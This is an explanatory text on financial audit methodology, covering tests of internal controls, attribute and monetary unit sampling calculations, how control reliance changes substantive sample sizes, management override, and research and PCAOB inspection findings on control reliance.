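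The evidence must also cover the period of reliance, which is the part of the financial year, or all of it, for which the auditor plans to change the substantive work because of the controls. Auditors often test controls before the year ends and then decide what further evidence they need for the remaining months. They need more if the remaining period is long, if the company has changed the control, or if they plan to rely on it heavily. For a control over a year-end inventory count, evidence from that date may be enough.

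Suppose a company replaces a poor matching procedure with a good one in July. The auditor's separate opinion on internal control covers controls as they stand at year-end, so it can be favourable if the new procedure has run long enough to be tested. That opinion would not justify assessing control risk as low for purchases from January to June. To rely on controls in those months too, the auditor must test the old procedure separately.

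### The arithmetic of a clean sample

Many controls operate thousands of times a year, so auditors test a sample. In attribute sampling, they check whether each item has a certain attribute, in this case a deviation, which is a failure to apply the control as prescribed. The method works for controls that leave a record, but it generally does not suit those that depend on dividing duties between people.

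The auditor first sets the tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would still support the planned control risk. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives 5% or less as an example for an auditor who plans a low control risk and has no other tests of the control. A rate of 10% or more may be reasonable if the planned control risk is higher or other tests also provide evidence.

The auditor then decides how much risk to accept that the sample will make the control look more effective than it is. The PCAOB calls this the risk of assessing control risk too low and suggests 5% to 10% for auditors who prefer to quantify it.

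Let $p$ be the true deviation rate in a large population and $n$ the number of items in a random sample. Each item is free of deviations with probability $1-p$, so the chance of finding none is

$$P(\text{no deviations}) = (1-p)^n.$$

In the PCAOB's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no deviations would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. As with a clean audit opinion, this isn't the chance that the control is bad given a clean result.

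If the auditor accepts one deviation as well, the chance of passing the control is much higher. Any of the 60 items could be the one with the deviation, so

$$P(\text{at most one}) = 0.95^{60} + 60 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{59} \approx 0.19.$$

The PCAOB says that two or more deviations in this sample may make the sampling risk too high, but it does not discuss what happens with only one. One deviation in 60 gives a risk of 19%, almost twice the upper end of the PCAOB's 5% to 10% range, so an auditor who follows that range should not accept one deviation either.

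To find the smallest sample that can pass with no deviations, the auditor sets the chance of a clean result at the tolerable rate to no more than the acceptable risk $\beta$:

$$(1-p)^n \le \beta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the result is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. With $\beta = 0.10$, it is 44.9, so the auditor needs 45. The table also gives sample sizes for a tolerable rate of 10% and for tests that allow one deviation.

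| Tolerable rate | Risk of assessing control risk too low | Items if no deviations are allowed | Items if one deviation is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 77 |
| 10% | 5% | 29 | 46 |
| 10% | 10% | 22 | 38 |

Population size hardly affects the required sample size unless the population is small. An auditor needs to test about 59 invoices whether the company processed 10,000 or a million.

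The smallest sample can create more work overall if it leads the auditor to reject a good control. Suppose the clerk fails to apply the control to only 1% of invoices, well within the tolerable 5%. A sample of 59 has a 45% chance of containing at least one deviation, which would cause the auditor to wrongly reject the control. If the auditor instead tests 93 invoices and allows one deviation, the chance of wrongly rejecting the control falls to 24%. The PCAOB treats this error as a matter of efficiency because it normally leads to unnecessary substantive testing rather than a wrong opinion.

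Auditors estimate the deviation rate before they choose a sample size, perhaps by looking at a few items or at last year's results. According to the Australian Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), they ordinarily don't test a control if they expect an unacceptably high rate. The AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), which matched the international sampling standard and applied to periods beginning before 15 December 2021, also warns against testing a block of consecutive items. For example, sixty invoices from one week in March would mostly show what the clerk did that week.

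These calculations assume random selection. Auditors may also use nonstatistical sampling, which relies on their judgement, but the PCAOB expects the sample to be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. Under either method, auditors ordinarily count an item as a deviation if its document is missing and they have no other way to check the control. Otherwise a company could hide control failures by losing the documents that show them. If the sample includes a properly voided cheque, the auditor replaces it with another item because the control did not apply to it.

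### From a deviation rate to control risk

A missed approval doesn't always mean a wrong figure, so the deviation rate can differ greatly from the share of errors that get past a control. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 200 are wrong. The clerk skips the match on 5% of invoices and overlooks one error in five on the rest. If errors are equally common among the skipped invoices, 10 wrong invoices get through because the clerk never checked them and 38 because the clerk checked them but overlooked the error.

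In this example, the deviation rate is 5%, about 0.5% of all invoices enter the accounts wrongly, and 24% of the errors get past the control. An auditor who only looked for initials would find only the 5% deviation rate. The share of errors that get past the control would be higher if the clerk tended to skip the match during a December rush, when suppliers might make more mistakes.

Control risk concerns only errors large enough to matter, so even the 24% does not measure it. The errors in the 48 wrong invoices might total a few hundred dollars, or one of them might overstate a purchase by $2 million. The PCAOB says that an auditor who believes the controls would stop material misstatements about half the time should set control risk at 50%. It gives no formula for deriving such a belief from a clean sample of 60. The auditor forms it by judging the controls, the deviations, and the assurance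 that the sample and other tests provide.

Some controls are useful only in combination. The clerk's match against the delivery record is of little use unless the storeroom staff count the goods before signing that record. Suppose the staff skip the count on 4% of deliveries and the clerk skips the match on 4% of invoices. Each rate is below a tolerable rate of 5%, so an auditor who tests the controls separately could accept both. But if the lapses affect different purchases, the combined protection fails on 8% of purchases.

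For this reason, the PCAOB requires auditors to treat such controls as a single procedure. The auditor follows each sampled purchase through both steps and records a deviation if either failed.

### Automated controls and evidence from earlier years

Fatigue and time pressure do not affect a computer program that blocks payment unless the invoice, order and delivery record agree. According to the FRC, auditors may not need to test such a control more extensively, because it should work consistently unless somebody changes the program or the data it uses. But the program will also repeat any mistake it contains, so the auditor first has to establish that it works as intended.

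After that, the auditor depends on general IT controls, which govern who can change programs, who has access to them, and how staff run the computer systems. If these controls are effective and the auditor continues to test them, the PCAOB allows benchmarking, in which the auditor tests the automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor checks that the control has not changed instead of repeating the test, perhaps using a reliable record of when the company's programs were last compiled. Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software if the vendor does not let customers alter the source code.

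An unchanged program can still start to give wrong results. If a program calculates interest from a table of rates, an error in the table will make the interest wrong. A check written for files that contain only positive amounts may stop working when the company begins to record credits, which are negative. Auditors therefore need to establish a new baseline from time to time.

If a general IT control is deficient, the auditor can investigate whether the weakness caused any harm. Suppose some employees had inappropriate access to a payment program. The auditor could inspect the system's log to see whether they used the program, if they could not alter the log. The auditor could also check whether IT managers regularly reviewed access, or reconcile the program's output with an independent record such as a bank statement.

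Evidence about manual controls goes out of date more quickly because people leave or become careless. The PCAOB requires auditors to obtain some evidence each year about the design and operation of every control they rely on, though good results from earlier audits can reduce the amount. The FRC is more lenient, allowing British auditors to rely on a test from one of the previous two audits if the control has not changed and does not address a significant risk. They must test each such control at least once in every three audits and some of them every year. If a control has changed in a way that matters, such as using a new method to calculate a figure, they must test it in the current audit.

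The British rules are a version of ISA 330, an international standard that is under revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), published its proposals on 5 August in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, a consultation open until 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standards.

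### When a control fails its test

One deviation does not automatically make a control ineffective, because even a good control lapses occasionally. But one may be more than the planned sample allows, and the PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

The auditor has to find out why each deviation happened. A new employee may have misunderstood the procedure, or somebody may have bypassed it deliberately, which could indicate fraud. If all the deviations come from one warehouse, the auditor may decide to examine every item from there. The AUASB permits the auditor to treat a deviation as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, and only after further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected.

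If the control is ineffective, the auditor can test other controls over the same assertion, or raise the assessed control risk and change the substantive tests to match. A substitute control has to be precise enough to catch the errors the ineffective control was meant to catch. For example, a finance chief who investigates only when spending exceeds the budget by $1 million will not reliably catch a $300,000 error, even if that amount is material.

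The auditor may also extend the sample, but this increases the risk of accepting a bad control. Suppose an auditor finds one deviation in 59 items and tests 34 more, hoping to pass the control under the 93-item plan in the table. A control with a true deviation rate of 5% can now pass either with no deviations in the first 59 items or with one in the first 59 and none in the next 34. Its total chance of passing is about 7.5%, not the 5% the auditor intended. An auditor who wants the option of a second stage should allow for it when choosing the first sample.

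A failed control can also affect the separate opinion on internal control. A company has a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. The auditor must then give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts turn out to be right.

Auditors sometimes discover a control failure only through substantive tests. According to the FRC, a material misstatement found by the auditor is a strong indicator of a significant deficiency in internal control. The auditor may then have to revise a control risk assessment that the earlier tests of controls seemed to support.

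### Management override

Senior managers can override controls that work well on other employees. A finance chief could tell an employee to record a false sale, or could add an entry to the accounts after the clerks have finished their checks. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* warns that fraudulent reporting often involves the override of controls that otherwise appear to operate effectively.

Attribute sampling is poorly suited to finding this kind of fraud. If a company makes 10,000 accounting entries in a year and one of them is a $50 million fabrication, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it. The deviation rate is one in 10,000, far below any tolerable rate an auditor would normally set, so the auditor could correctly conclude from a clean sample that the rate is tolerable and still miss the fraud. Managers and employees may also collude to give the auditor false evidence that the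 controls worked, such as a forged signature or electronic approval, and the PCAOB acknowledges that auditors are not trained to authenticate documents.

The PCAOB therefore requires some procedures to address override, however good the controls appear. Auditors must look for bias in accounting estimates, partly by comparing last year's estimates with what happened. If a company underestimated its bad debts last year, for example, the auditor would consider whether managers were trying to inflate its profits and might do so again. For large transactions outside the normal course of business, auditors have to understand the business purpose and consider whether the deal was meant to commit or hide fraud. They should also make some of their work unpredictable, for instance by arriving unannounced or testing items they would normally skip as too small.

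Auditors must also test journal entries, the records through which a company posts amounts to its accounts. Effective controls over these entries may reduce the testing needed, but auditors still have to select specific entries and examine the support for them. When choosing entries, they consider features common in fraudulent ones, such as round numbers, a seldom-used account, an author who rarely makes entries, or a posting at the end of the period with little explanation.

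In January 2025, the PCAOB's staff published guidance on testing journal entries. *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Auditor Liability Bulletin, lists common deficiencies the staff found. Some auditors had tested none of the entries that met their own criteria for fraud, and some had not checked that their list of entries was complete. An auditor cannot select a false entry for testing if a manager has already removed it from the list.

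## How control reliance changes the size of the substantive sample

The auditor estimates control risk from tests of controls, then uses the audit risk equation to calculate TD, the allowable risk of incorrect acceptance for the sample of detailed tests. The auditor must then convert TD into a number of items to examine, which is simplest with a method that treats each dollar in an account as a separate sampling unit.

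### Sampling by the dollar

Suppose a company's customers owe it $10 million. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars, each with the same chance of selection, and examines the whole debt that contains each selected dollar. A larger debt is therefore more likely to be examined. If the auditor picked customers at random instead, a debt of $90 would be as likely to be examined as one of $900,000, although an error in the smaller debt could do little harm. The AICPA's 1992 guide compares each dollar to a hook with the rest of the debt attached. That guide calls the method probability-proportional-to-size sampling, while the 2025 edition calls it monetary unit sampling.

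To make 60 selections, the auditor divides the $10 million into 60 equal intervals of $166,667 and picks a random starting point in the first, say the 40,000th dollar. The auditor then adds up the debts in the order they are listed and selects the ones that contain the 40,000th dollar, the 206,667th, and so on. A debt half as large as the interval has a 50% chance of selection, and one at least as large as the interval is certain to be selected. A very large debt may be selected several times, but the auditor examines it only once.

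The method is designed to find overstatements. If the company records a $100,000 debt as $100, the error is large but the debt is very unlikely to be selected, and a debt recorded at zero cannot be selected at all. Auditors worried about understatements need a separate test.

### From a risk to a number of items

Let $t$ be the tolerable misstatement as a share of the account's book value. If the auditor can tolerate an error of $500,000 in the $10 million, $t$ is 5%. If exactly $500,000 of the recorded debts do not exist, the chance that none of the $n$ selected dollars belongs to one of them has the same form as the chance of a clean test of controls:

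$$(1-t)^n \approx e^{-nt}.$$

The auditor wants this chance to be no higher than TD, so

$$e^{-nt} = TD \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1/TD)}{t}.$$

The approximation makes the sample slightly larger than necessary. *Planning*, a chapter on audit sample sizes for users of the software package jfa, compares methods for a tolerable misstatement of 3% and a risk of 5%. The exact calculation for a population of 1,000 items gives a sample of 94. The formula used for tests of controls, which ignores population size, gives 99, and the approximation gives 100. jfa uses the approximation by default because it is the most cautious.

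Debts that don't exist at all are the hardest case for an auditor looking for any sign of error. If the same $500,000 error came from debts recorded at twice their proper value, those debts would have a book value of $1 million, and each selected dollar would have a 10% chance of revealing one.

Substituting the audit risk equation for TD gives the general formula:

$$n = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{IR \times CR \times AP}{AR}\right).$$

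The table applies it to the $10 million account, with audit risk set at 5% and both inherent risk and analytical procedures risk set at 1.

| Control risk | TD | Selections | Interval between selected dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 60 | $167,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 47 | $213,000 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 36 | $278,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 | $714,000 |

In the last row, the sample would miss a material error half the time, so it offers little protection if the control assessment is wrong.

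Auditors who sample by judgement can get similar results from a rule of thumb in the AICPA's guide. They divide the book value by the tolerable misstatement and multiply by 3 if they rely little or not at all on controls and other tests, by 2.3 if they rely on them somewhat, and by 1.5 if they rely on them considerably. These factors are close to $\ln(1/TD)$ for risks of 5%, 10% and 22%. For this account, they give samples of 60, 46 and 30 items. The auditor then enlarges the sample, perhaps from 80 items to 110 in the guide's example, because selection by judgement is usually less efficient.

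### When the auditor expects errors

These sample sizes assume that the auditor will find no errors, and a single error can make them too small. Suppose an auditor with a control risk of 50% makes 47 selections and finds one small debt that does not exist. Each selection represents about $213,000 of the account, so the best estimate of the total error is also about $213,000. That is well below the tolerable $500,000, but the true error could be much larger.

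To allow for this, the auditor calculates an upper limit by multiplying the interval by a factor that depends on TD and the number of errors. For a TD of 10%, the AICPA's factor is 2.31 with no errors and 3.89 with one. The upper limit is therefore about $491,000 if the sample has no errors and $828,000 if it contains one debt that does not exist. An error in only part of a debt counts in proportion, so a single debt overstated by 20% would give a limit of about $559,000, which is still too high.

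An auditor who expects some errors starts with a larger sample. In an AICPA example, a $500,000 account with a tolerable misstatement of $15,000 requires a sample of 100 items at a TD of 5% if the auditor expects no errors. An auditor who expects errors of $3,000 multiplies that amount by 1.6 and subtracts the resulting $4,800 from the tolerable misstatement. The remaining $10,200 gives a sample of 147 items.

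The guide also has a table of sample sizes. The entries below are for a tolerable misstatement of 5%, as in the $10 million account. The table rounds to the nearest whole number, so it gives 46 items where the formula, rounded up, gives 47.

| Expected error as a share of the tolerable misstatement | TD 5% | TD 10% | TD 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| 20% | 92 | 68 | 18 |
| 40% | 162 | 114 | 23 |

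Halving control risk (moving from the first column to the second) reduces the sample by 14 items if the auditor expects no errors, but by 48 if the auditor expects errors of 40% of the tolerable amount. The larger reduction may be hard to justify, because an auditor who expects that much error to remain in the accounts also has reason to doubt the controls.

### What reliance saves

For a sample in which the auditor expects no errors, the logarithm separates the contribution of each risk:

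$$n = \frac{\ln(1/AR) - \ln(1/IR) - \ln(1/CR) - \ln(1/AP)}{t}.$$

Lowering control risk from the maximum to CR therefore saves

$$\frac{\ln(1/CR)}{t}$$

items, whatever the other risks are, as long as the sample does not shrink to nothing. Each halving of control risk saves the same number of items. With $t$ at 5%, a control risk of 50% saves about 14, and a control risk of 25% saves about 28.

The lower rating removes only 14 items from the substantive sample, fewer than the auditor must test to justify it. For a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, the auditor must test 45 to 60 items and find no deviations. For a rate of 10%, the number is 22 to 29. If every test takes the same effort, an auditor looking at this account alone should skip the tests of controls and examine 60 debts.

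The PCAOB's *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, since replaced, told auditors to weigh the extra work on controls against the substantive work it would save. The AICPA applies the same reasoning to a four-stage control test that may require up to 203 items. An auditor who finds two or three deviations in the second stage may decide to stop, because testing up to 102 more items could take more work than relying on the control would save.

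Reliance becomes more attractive if the same control supports several samples. Suppose $m$ tests of a control, each costing $c_c$, support reliance in $k$ substantive samples with the same $t$, and each substantive item costs $c_s$. Reliance pays if

$$k\,c_s\,\frac{\ln(1/CR)}{t} > m\,c_c.$$

A control that matches invoices to delivery records, for example, may reduce the testing of purchases, inventory and the amounts owed to suppliers. With a control risk of 50%, a $t$ of 5% and equal costs, relying on the control removes a total of 69 items from five samples, which is more than the 60 tests of the control.

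Substantive tests may also take longer per item. To confirm a debt, an auditor writes to the customer, waits for an answer and investigates any disagreement. In an AICPA case study, 25 of 115 customers did not confirm their balances, so the auditor had to check those debts in another way. If a confirmation takes two hours on average and a control test takes 15 minutes, doing 60 control tests to avoid 14 confirmations takes 15 hours and saves 28.

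A smaller tolerable misstatement also increases the saving. With equal costs and a control risk of 50%, relying on controls reduces a single substantive sample by more than 60 items when $t$ is below about 1.2%, or $116,000 on the $10 million account.

Many auditors of large US public companies have to test controls anyway, because they give a separate opinion on them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, they should design these tests to serve both the audit of controls and the audit of the financial statements. Relying on controls then adds only the cost of any further evidence, such as tests covering earlier months of the year. The formula also leaves out savings that do not affect the number of items in the sample. An auditor who relies on controls may be able to do some substantive work before the year ends, or use a less demanding procedure.

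jfa's *Walkthrough of the classical audit sampling workflow* shows how much expected errors can change the calculation. Its fictional construction company has 3,500 rental invoices worth $1.4 million. The auditor sets the tolerable misstatement at 5%, allows for errors of 2.5% in the sample and rates control risk at 60%. The resulting TD is 8.3%, and the sample has 178 items. For the same tolerable and expected errors, the AICPA's table requires 231 items at a TD of 5%, so reliance saves 53. The formula for a sample without errors would give a saving of only 10.

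The auditor in this example finds no errors, which puts the upper limit at 1.4% of the account. A sample of 50 would have been enough if the auditor had expected none. The cautious allowance for errors, based on last year's audit, added far more work than reliance on the controls removed.

### Where the trade stops

If control risk for the $10 million account were 5%, the formula would give a sample size of zero. The auditor would still need some substantive evidence for each relevant assertion of a significant account, though it could come from analytical procedures. *AS 2301* calls for more of this evidence where an assertion is especially vulnerable to human lapses or management override.

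For significant risks, the PCAOB requires tests of details that address the specific risk, so analytical procedures alone are not enough. All fraud risks are significant, and an unusual transaction may also create a significant risk. If a company records a large, unusual sale in the last week of the year, the auditor cannot rely solely on good sales controls and a plausible revenue trend. Auditors must also reconcile the financial statements with the accounting records and examine material adjustments the company made while preparing the statements.

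Auditors should also separately examine any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, such as one large enough to contain a material error on its own. Monetary unit sampling selects these items automatically when reliance is low. At the maximum control risk, the interval in the $10 million account is $167,000, so every debt of $500,000 or more is selected. Once TD exceeds about 37%, the interval is larger than the tolerable misstatement, and the sample can miss a debt that is material on its own. At a control risk of 10%, the interval is $714,000, and a fictitious debt of $600,000 has a 16% chance of not being selected.

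Control reliance also reduces the number of debts examined by less when the auditor examines every large item. Suppose eight customers owe $750,000 each and many small customers owe the remaining $4 million. Of the 60 selections at the maximum control risk, 36 fall on the eight large debts, so the auditor examines only 32 different debts. Lowering control risk to 50% reduces this to 27. The auditor therefore examines five fewer debts, compared with the 13 fewer selections in the table, because the eight largest debts need examining in either case.

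For some accounts, the auditor may not need to sample the smaller items. The AICPA gives the example of a company that buys $2 million of fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Five purchases account for $1.6 million, and 400 small ones make up the rest. The auditor examines all five, and may decide not to sample the remaining $400,000 if the controls justify substantial reliance, the ledger contains no unusual entries and analytical procedures suggest no material error. *AS 2301* requires an auditor who tests only selected items to consider whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the rest. If there is, the auditor must perform substantive procedures on those items too.

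### One sample for two purposes

Auditors can avoid some duplication by using a dual-purpose sample, which tests the control and the amount on the same transactions. The PCAOB says that this sample should be as large as the larger of the two it replaces. Suppose the $10 million is now a year's purchases, and the auditor needs 60 invoices to test the clerk's match and 47 to test the amounts at a control risk of 50%. A single sample of 60 invoices serves both purposes, while separate samples would require 107.

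An auditor who did not rely on the control would also examine 60 invoices, but would check only the amounts. The dual-purpose sample therefore does not reduce the number of purchase invoices examined, though the evidence about the clerk may support smaller samples elsewhere. If the auditor accepts a 10% sampling risk in the control test, which needs only 45 invoices, the combined sample falls to 47. The auditor then examines 13 fewer invoices but makes two checks on each.

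The two purposes can require different ways of selecting invoices. A control should work on every transaction regardless of its value, so a sample of only large invoices is generally unsuitable for testing it. The AICPA allows auditors to use monetary unit sampling for tests of controls, but the result describes the share of dollars processed without the control, rather than the share of invoices. If the clerk checks large invoices carefully and approves small ones without checking them, the share of dollars will be much lower than the share of invoices. The share of dollars may be more useful to an auditor concerned with material overstatements.

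The auditor also has to choose the substantive sample size before knowing whether the control passes. The PCAOB therefore expects the auditor to make a preliminary assessment that the risk of the deviation rate exceeding the tolerable rate is acceptably low. If the auditor tests 47 invoices and the control fails, control risk may have to return to the maximum. The auditor would then need a substantive sample of 60 items and have to examine at least 13 more.

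### Revising control risk after the sample

Substantive tests can also lead the auditor to change an earlier control rating. If the tests find larger or more frequent errors than the assessed risks suggest, the PCAOB requires the auditor to revise the assessments and consider whether other tests based on them are still adequate.

The auditor who found one nonexistent debt in 47 selections calculated an upper limit of $828,000 using a control risk of 50%. That limit already reflected the error's effect on the estimated misstatement. Suppose the auditor investigates and concludes that the controls over these debts do not work. The auditor then no longer has a reason to accept a higher sampling risk. With control risk at the maximum, TD falls to 5%, the factor for one error rises to 4.75, and the upper limit becomes about $1.01 million.

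A control failure may also affect the testing of other accounts. In the AICPA's example, many errors in customers' balances lead the auditor to reconsider the controls over sales and cash receipts, along with other tests that relied on them. If the auditor had cut 14 items from each of five samples because of one control, they would have to test about 70 more items when that control failed.

A clean substantive sample, by contrast, is no substitute for testing the control, because few errors may have arisen in the first place. In the earlier example of 10,000 invoices, 200 arrived with errors and the clerk let 48 of them through. A random sample of 47 invoices would contain no errors about 80% of the time. If the clerk had caught none of the errors, the sample would still be clean about 39% of the time.

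The clean sample is therefore only about twice as likely with the useful clerk as with the useless one. It is weak evidence that the clerk's check works, and it would be weaker if suppliers made fewer mistakes. The auditor has also already used the sample in the audit risk equation, through TD. Using the same result to lower control risk would count it twice, and could make a sample that was too small appear sufficient.

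### When direct tests are not enough

For some accounts, an auditor cannot make up for untested controls by testing more items. The PCAOB's older standard describes a telephone company whose computer system logs customers' calls, produces the bills and records the revenue. If the system fails to log some calls, the company does not bill for them, and there may be no other record of them. An auditor could check every recorded bill without discovering the missing revenue. The standard's other example is a company whose system orders goods by fixed rules and pays for them based on its own information about deliveries, without producing any other documents.

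Suppose 20% of the material errors that could get past the controls would leave no evidence outside such a system. Detection risk could then never fall below 20%, however many items the auditor examined. With inherent risk at the maximum and a target audit risk of 5%, the equation requires

$$CR \le \frac{0.05}{1 \times 0.20} = 0.25.$$

The auditor would have to find evidence that the controls stop at least three quarters of material errors. The cost comparison no longer matters, because if the tests show that the controls are weak, the auditor cannot reach the target by examining more bills.

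The PCAOB warns that similar limits can apply to accounting estimates that depend on complex models or processes. Auditors must also test controls when they rely on those controls for the accuracy and completeness of financial information used in other audit procedures. When auditors test an assertion mainly through its controls, the PCAOB expects more persuasive evidence from those tests, because fewer direct tests remain that could reveal a mistaken rating.

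## What studies and inspections show about relying on controls

Researchers have studied auditors' files, hours and fees to see whether auditors do more substantive work where controls are weak and less where controls are good. They have found more evidence of the increase than of the reduction. PCAOB inspectors check whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions, including evidence about the controls they relied on.

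### Whether the work follows the risk

Company size explains much of the variation in audit hours. Bell, Knechel and Willingham (1994), in *An Exploratory Analysis of the Determinants of Audit Engagement Resource Allocations*, studied 249 clients of one large international accounting firm between 1986 and 1989. Audits of the smallest tenth, with average assets of $1.3 million, took an average of 257 hours, while audits of the largest tenth, with average assets of about $1 billion, took 5,700. The researchers estimated the hours a client of a given size would normally need, then compared audits that took less time than estimated with those that took more.

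Auditors relied on controls to a moderate or extensive degree in 9% of the quicker audits and 10% of the slower ones, which suggests that this reliance did not save hours. Clients with poor or virtually no controls made up 7% of each group. By contrast, among clients with assets above $25 million, inherent risk was low in 57% of the quicker audits and only 23% of the slower ones. After adjusting for size and complexity, low inherent risk was associated with about 670 fewer hours at these clients.

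O'Keefe, Simunic and Stein had already analysed the same 249 audits, so the two papers are not independent evidence. *Evidence on the Audit Risk Model* (Hogan and Wilkins, 2008) reports that O'Keefe and colleagues found audit hours varied with a client's size, complexity, debt and inherent risk, but not with reliance on controls. It cites two later studies, by Hackenbrack and Knechel and by Felix and colleagues, that also found no link between audit effort and control reliance.

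However, total hours are a poor measure of whether auditors follow the model, because tests of controls can take as much work as the substantive tests they replace. In addition, only about a tenth of the audits that Bell and colleagues studied involved moderate or extensive reliance on controls, which left little variation in reliance to measure.

Auditors' own files show more directly what they planned to test. In a 1999 study of receivables that used files from actual audits, Mock and Wright found that the kinds of tests changed somewhat from year to year as the risks changed, but the amount of testing did not. They concluded that auditors did not adjust their plans strongly for risk. Most of their risk factors concerned inherent risk, but they also included a numerical rating of control risk. Hogan and Wilkins point out that many studies of this kind used small samples from a single firm.

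Reliance may also affect the timing of audit work. *The Effect of an Internal Audit Function on Audit Effort* (2005), a study of files from a large accounting firm, examined reliance on a client's internal auditors, the employees who check the company's own operations. Where reliance was high, the external auditors did not significantly change the nature or extent of their procedures, but they moved work from year-end to earlier months, a benefit that researchers would miss if they counted only hours or sample items.

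The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to disclose problems with their controls, which gave researchers a new source of data. Hogan and Wilkins compared 284 companies that disclosed control deficiencies between November 2003 and November 2004 with 6,451 observations of companies in the same industries. They used audit fees from the year before the disclosure, since later fees would include the cost of documenting and testing controls under the new law. After allowing for other known influences on fees, they found that companies with deficient controls paid about 35% more, and that the extra fee rose with the severity of the problem. They assumed that the deficiency already existed in the earlier year, which is supported by the many disclosures mentioning that the auditor had reported the problem during the previous audit.

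A higher fee can pay for more testing, but an auditor may also charge more because a client is risky. Hogan and Wilkins could not rule out the second explanation. Bae, Choi and colleagues, who had data on hours as well as fees, found that auditors worked longer where controls were weak and also charged these clients a significant premium, so part of the 35% may be a charge for risk. The evidence that auditors respond to weak controls is reasonably good, but it does not show that they do much less when controls are strong.

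### How large firms set their samples

Firms' sampling policies follow the model more closely than the studies of hours might suggest. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, sent open-ended questions to the national offices of six international accounting firms, including the Big Four of Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The answers describe what the firms tell their staff to do, which may differ from what audit teams do.

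The firms generally expect no deviations when they plan tests of controls. Most set a tolerable deviation rate of 5% to 10% and a confidence level of 90% to 95%, which means accepting a 5% to 10% risk of assessing control risk too low. Christensen and colleagues calculate that these choices give samples of 22 to 59 items. One firm uses a confidence level as low as 60% in some cases, perhaps for audits without a separate opinion on the controls.

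All six firms vary the confidence level for substantive samples according to the other evidence. The highest level is 95% or 96% at every firm, but the lowest is 30% at one and 63% at another. The firm that goes down to 30% does so when inherent and control risk are low and analytical procedures are effective, which in the model's terms means it tolerates a 70% risk of incorrect acceptance.

These differences would greatly affect the sample size for the earlier $10 million account, with a tolerable misstatement of 5% and no expected errors. All six firms would make about 60 selections at their highest confidence level. At their lowest, the firm that goes down to 30% would make 8 and the firm that stops at 63% would make 20. A sample of 8 makes sense only if the other evidence is very good. The survey cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the controls, because the firms also consider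 inherent risk and analytical procedures.

The firms also disagree about what to do when an auditor finds a deviation in a control test. Two allow the auditor to double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appear. Another usually changes the substantive tests instead, because it expects a larger sample to turn up more deviations. Doubling adds little sampling risk if the first sample contained only one deviation. With an initial sample of 59, a control with a true deviation rate of 5% would pass 5.6% of the time under this rule, compared with 4.8% without a second sample.

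How auditors choose the items is a more serious problem. Five of the six firms permit haphazard selection for tests of controls, in which the auditor follows no deliberate pattern but doesn't use random numbers either. Only one of the five requires a larger sample when selection is haphazard. If an auditor unconsciously avoids awkward files, the risk of passing a bad control can be much higher than the formula for random samples gives.

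An expert at one of the firms said that teams sometimes fail to project a small error in the sample to the whole account, and so do not see that the account could be materially wrong. One firm forbids staff to treat an error as a one-off, while another lets them do so without consulting anyone outside the team.

### Whether audits that test controls are better

An integrated audit covers both a company's accounts and its controls. Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson's *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (2018) compared small US public companies that had integrated audits with those whose auditors gave an opinion only on the accounts, using data from 2007 to 2013. It found that integrated audits were associated with a higher likelihood of material misstatements, even though the extra evidence might be expected to make the opinion on the accounts more reliable.

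The audit risk equation shows how this could happen. Suppose an auditor tests a company's controls badly and sets control risk at 30% when it is really 60%. With inherent risk at the maximum and no other substantive work, the equation gives a TD of 16.7% for a target audit risk of 5%. Actual audit risk is then $0.60 \times 0.167$, or 10%. If the auditor had ignored the controls and used a TD of 5%, audit risk would have been 3%, less than a third as high.

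Bhaskar and colleagues had reason to suspect something similar, since earlier research and inspections had found auditors underreporting control weaknesses and doing too little to address the risks they identified. But their result is an association, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect misstatements, because US rules sort companies into them largely by the market value of their shares. The study does not show that a particular company would have had better accounts if its auditor had not audited its controls.

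When a company has to correct its published accounts, its auditor has often reported no material weakness in its controls beforehand. Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used the PCAOB's confidential records to investigate why in *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?* They found that a significant reason was the auditor's failure to identify the relevant controls. A larger sample would not have helped these auditors, because they were testing the wrong controls or missing some of the right ones.

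### What inspectors count as a deficiency

The PCAOB inspects accounting firms by reviewing parts of selected audits after the auditor has given an opinion. It lists the most serious findings in Part I.A of its report on each firm. A Part I.A deficiency means the auditor did not have sufficient appropriate evidence for the opinion on the accounts, the controls or both, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

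A Part I.A deficiency does not prove that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually lack the information to judge that, and only further work by the auditor can determine it. This work sometimes confirms the original opinion and sometimes reveals a material misstatement or a material weakness in the controls. DeFond and Lennox note in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* that auditors have also claimed that some findings reflect poor record-keeping rather than missing work.

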